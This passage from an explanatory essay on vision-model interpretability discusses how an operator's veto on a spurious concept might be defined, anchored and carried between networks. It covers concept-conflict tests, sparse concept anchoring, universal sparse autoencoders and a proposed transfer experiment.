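$$\langle \mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}\rangle=\mathbf{q}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{F}}\,\mathbf{d},\qquad \bar{\mathbf{F}}=\text{average of } p(1-p)\,\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}$$

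Here p is the predicted probability and **g** is the slope of the classifier's score with respect to the activations. The average covers images near the decision boundary. Two directions are similar if moving along either tends to change the prediction in the same way for the same images.

Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarity of each concept to an autoencoder feature. The three conflict if Z and the product S₁S₂ have opposite signs. For example, if a feature is similar to both concepts, the concepts ought to be similar to each other, and a negative Z contradicts this. The feature with the strongest conflict is a natural one to show the operator, although Parisini and colleagues don't build a veto on it.

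In 50 simulations, the measure was significantly higher for a round Earth, where depth affects both distances, than for a flat one (p = 0.005). A measure based on ordinary geometric similarity didn't distinguish the two (p = 0.12). The paper also reports that conflicts were detected in real language and vision tasks, and that adding the missing concept to the model rearranged the directions of the known ones.

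The test finds only certain gaps in the list. On the flat Earth, depth still helps to locate the target of the search, but it is unrelated to the two known distances, so it produces no conflict. The test could miss a hospital tag for the same reason if the tag is unrelated to the listed parts of the hand. If the classifier is linear in its activations, **g** is the same for every image, so Z always has the same sign as S₁S₂ and the test can't find any gaps. Finding no conflict is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

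### Forms in which a veto could travel

A veto that has to work across networks can be defined by example images with and without the concept, instead of by a unit or a feature number. This is the broadest option because every vision network accepts images. A program can use them to estimate the concept's direction in an ordinary network or to look for matching prototypes in a ProtoPNet.

However, the images may define the wrong concept. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, so the direction for "basketball" may stand for "orange" instead. The same images could even pick out shape in one network and colour in another. Pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the concept reduce this risk. They also supply the edits needed to test whether the veto worked.

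A text description is shorter than a set of example images and easier for a person to check. CLIP can turn it into a direction immediately, but a network trained only on images can't process text. Someone would first have to find or generate matching pictures, which brings back the problems of example images. Text is also ambiguous, since "water background" may or may not include boats, beaches or reflections on a wing.

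Reweighting the training set doesn't require locating a concept inside the network. In principle, an operator could review one model, use CBDebug to compute a weight for every training image, and train any other architecture with the same weights. But the weights depend on the first model's concept scores, so errors in those scores would carry over to every later network. Reweighting also requires some exceptions to the unwanted correlation in the data, such as waterbirds on land. And it requires retraining, so it can't correct a finished network whose training data the operator doesn't have.

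### Giving a concept a fixed place

The remaining option is to decide where a concept will be before training starts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, do this by adding a term to the training loss. The network scales its activations **z** to length 1, and images labelled with the concept add the penalty

$$1-\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

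where **v** is a direction fixed in advance, such as the first axis. A separate term keeps different images from crowding together. If several networks trained this way, "remove the first dimension" could mean the same thing in all of them.

The test used small autoencoders that compress a colour to four or five numbers and then reproduce it. The training anchored red to the first axis with about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064. Projecting out this axis raised the squared error for pure red from 0.00 to 0.28, about the error that an output of middle grey would give. The other tested colours stayed intact.

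Permanently deleting the weights of the first dimension also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, evidently because the network had used the other end of that axis too. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by adding a term that pushes all colours away from the reserved axis, while the anchor pulls red back. In the model they selected, deletion then affected red and none of the other tested colours.

They picked each model from 60 training runs, and the selectivity of permanent deletion varied considerably between runs. The tests used no photographs or classifier, and no two concepts appeared together. Photographs would be harder, because an image avoids the anchor penalty only if its activations lie entirely along **v**, which leaves the other dimensions at zero. A colour can be purely red, but the activations for a photograph of a gull on a lake have to represent the gull as well as the water.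 If most of the images labelled "water" also show waterbirds, the reserved axis could easily encode some of the birds' features too.

Anchoring also requires someone to suspect the concept before training. It might suit a hospital that already knows it wants to be able to remove sex or scanner type, but it doesn't help with a coincidence that an operator discovers after training.

### Do different networks have the same concepts?

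A veto would be easier to transfer between networks if they learned much the same concepts and differed only in where they stored them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concepts in DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They gave each network its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared one list of 6,144 features. Each training step encodes one network's activations as features and tries to rebuild all three networks' activations from them, so a feature is useful if it describes something that all three represent.

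They then checked how often a feature was active in all three networks on the same image patch. For the roughly 100 features that contributed most to the reconstruction, a feature active in one network was also active in both others in 50% to 80% of cases. Over the top 1,000 features, the average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ordinary transformer and 27% for DINOv2. The networks thus share the major concepts to a fair extent, but many of the other concepts are active on different patches in different networks.

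Some features were active only in DINOv2, including several for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. A veto on one of these would have nothing to act on in the other two networks. Joint training also favours features that the networks share. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the features on the joint list with those from autoencoders trained on each network separately, only 23% to 38% of the features had a reasonably similar partner.

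A shared feature may also respond to different things in different networks. In all three networks, one feature was active on brown grass in photographs. When the researchers generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, the images for some of the networks also contained birds. An operator who vetoed "brown grass" in every network might remove only background from one and part of the evidence about birds from another.

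None of their main experiments removes a concept. Li compared autoencoders trained on the same network and found that features that match well can still have different effects when removed. Matching features across networks is harder, so shared activity alone is not enough to show that a veto carries over from one network to another.

### An experiment on carrying a veto over

A direct test could train several kinds of network, such as a ProtoPNet, a word-based bottleneck, a ResNet and a vision transformer, on the same images with the same coincidence. The researchers would first have to confirm that each network relies on the coincidence, since some don't learn it. An operator would then review one network and record her veto as image pairs, a description or a set of training weights. A program would apply that veto to the other networks without further input from her.

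Edit invariance is the most suitable measure, because it requires only images and outputs and so works for every architecture. Let D be the share of predictions that change when someone adds or removes the concept. The success of the transfer could be

$$T=\frac{D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{carried}}}{D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{native}}}$$

where D<sub>native</sub> is the result when the operator reviews that network herself. Suppose changing the background changes 60% of a network's predictions before any veto, 10% after a native veto and 20% after the one carried over. Then T is 40/50, or 0.8. Carrying over a veto on an unrelated concept should give a value near 0.

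The result has to include accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same answer has D = 0. The test images should also come from a different source than the operator's examples. Otherwise the test could be circular, as it was when Anders and colleagues projected out the same vector they had added.

Waterbirds would be a convenient dataset to start with, because a program can put the same cut-out bird on any background to make pairs of images that differ only in background. If the native veto worked on a network and the carried one didn't, the translation would be at fault. The researchers could then compare image pairs, text and training weights on that network to see which form lost the concept.
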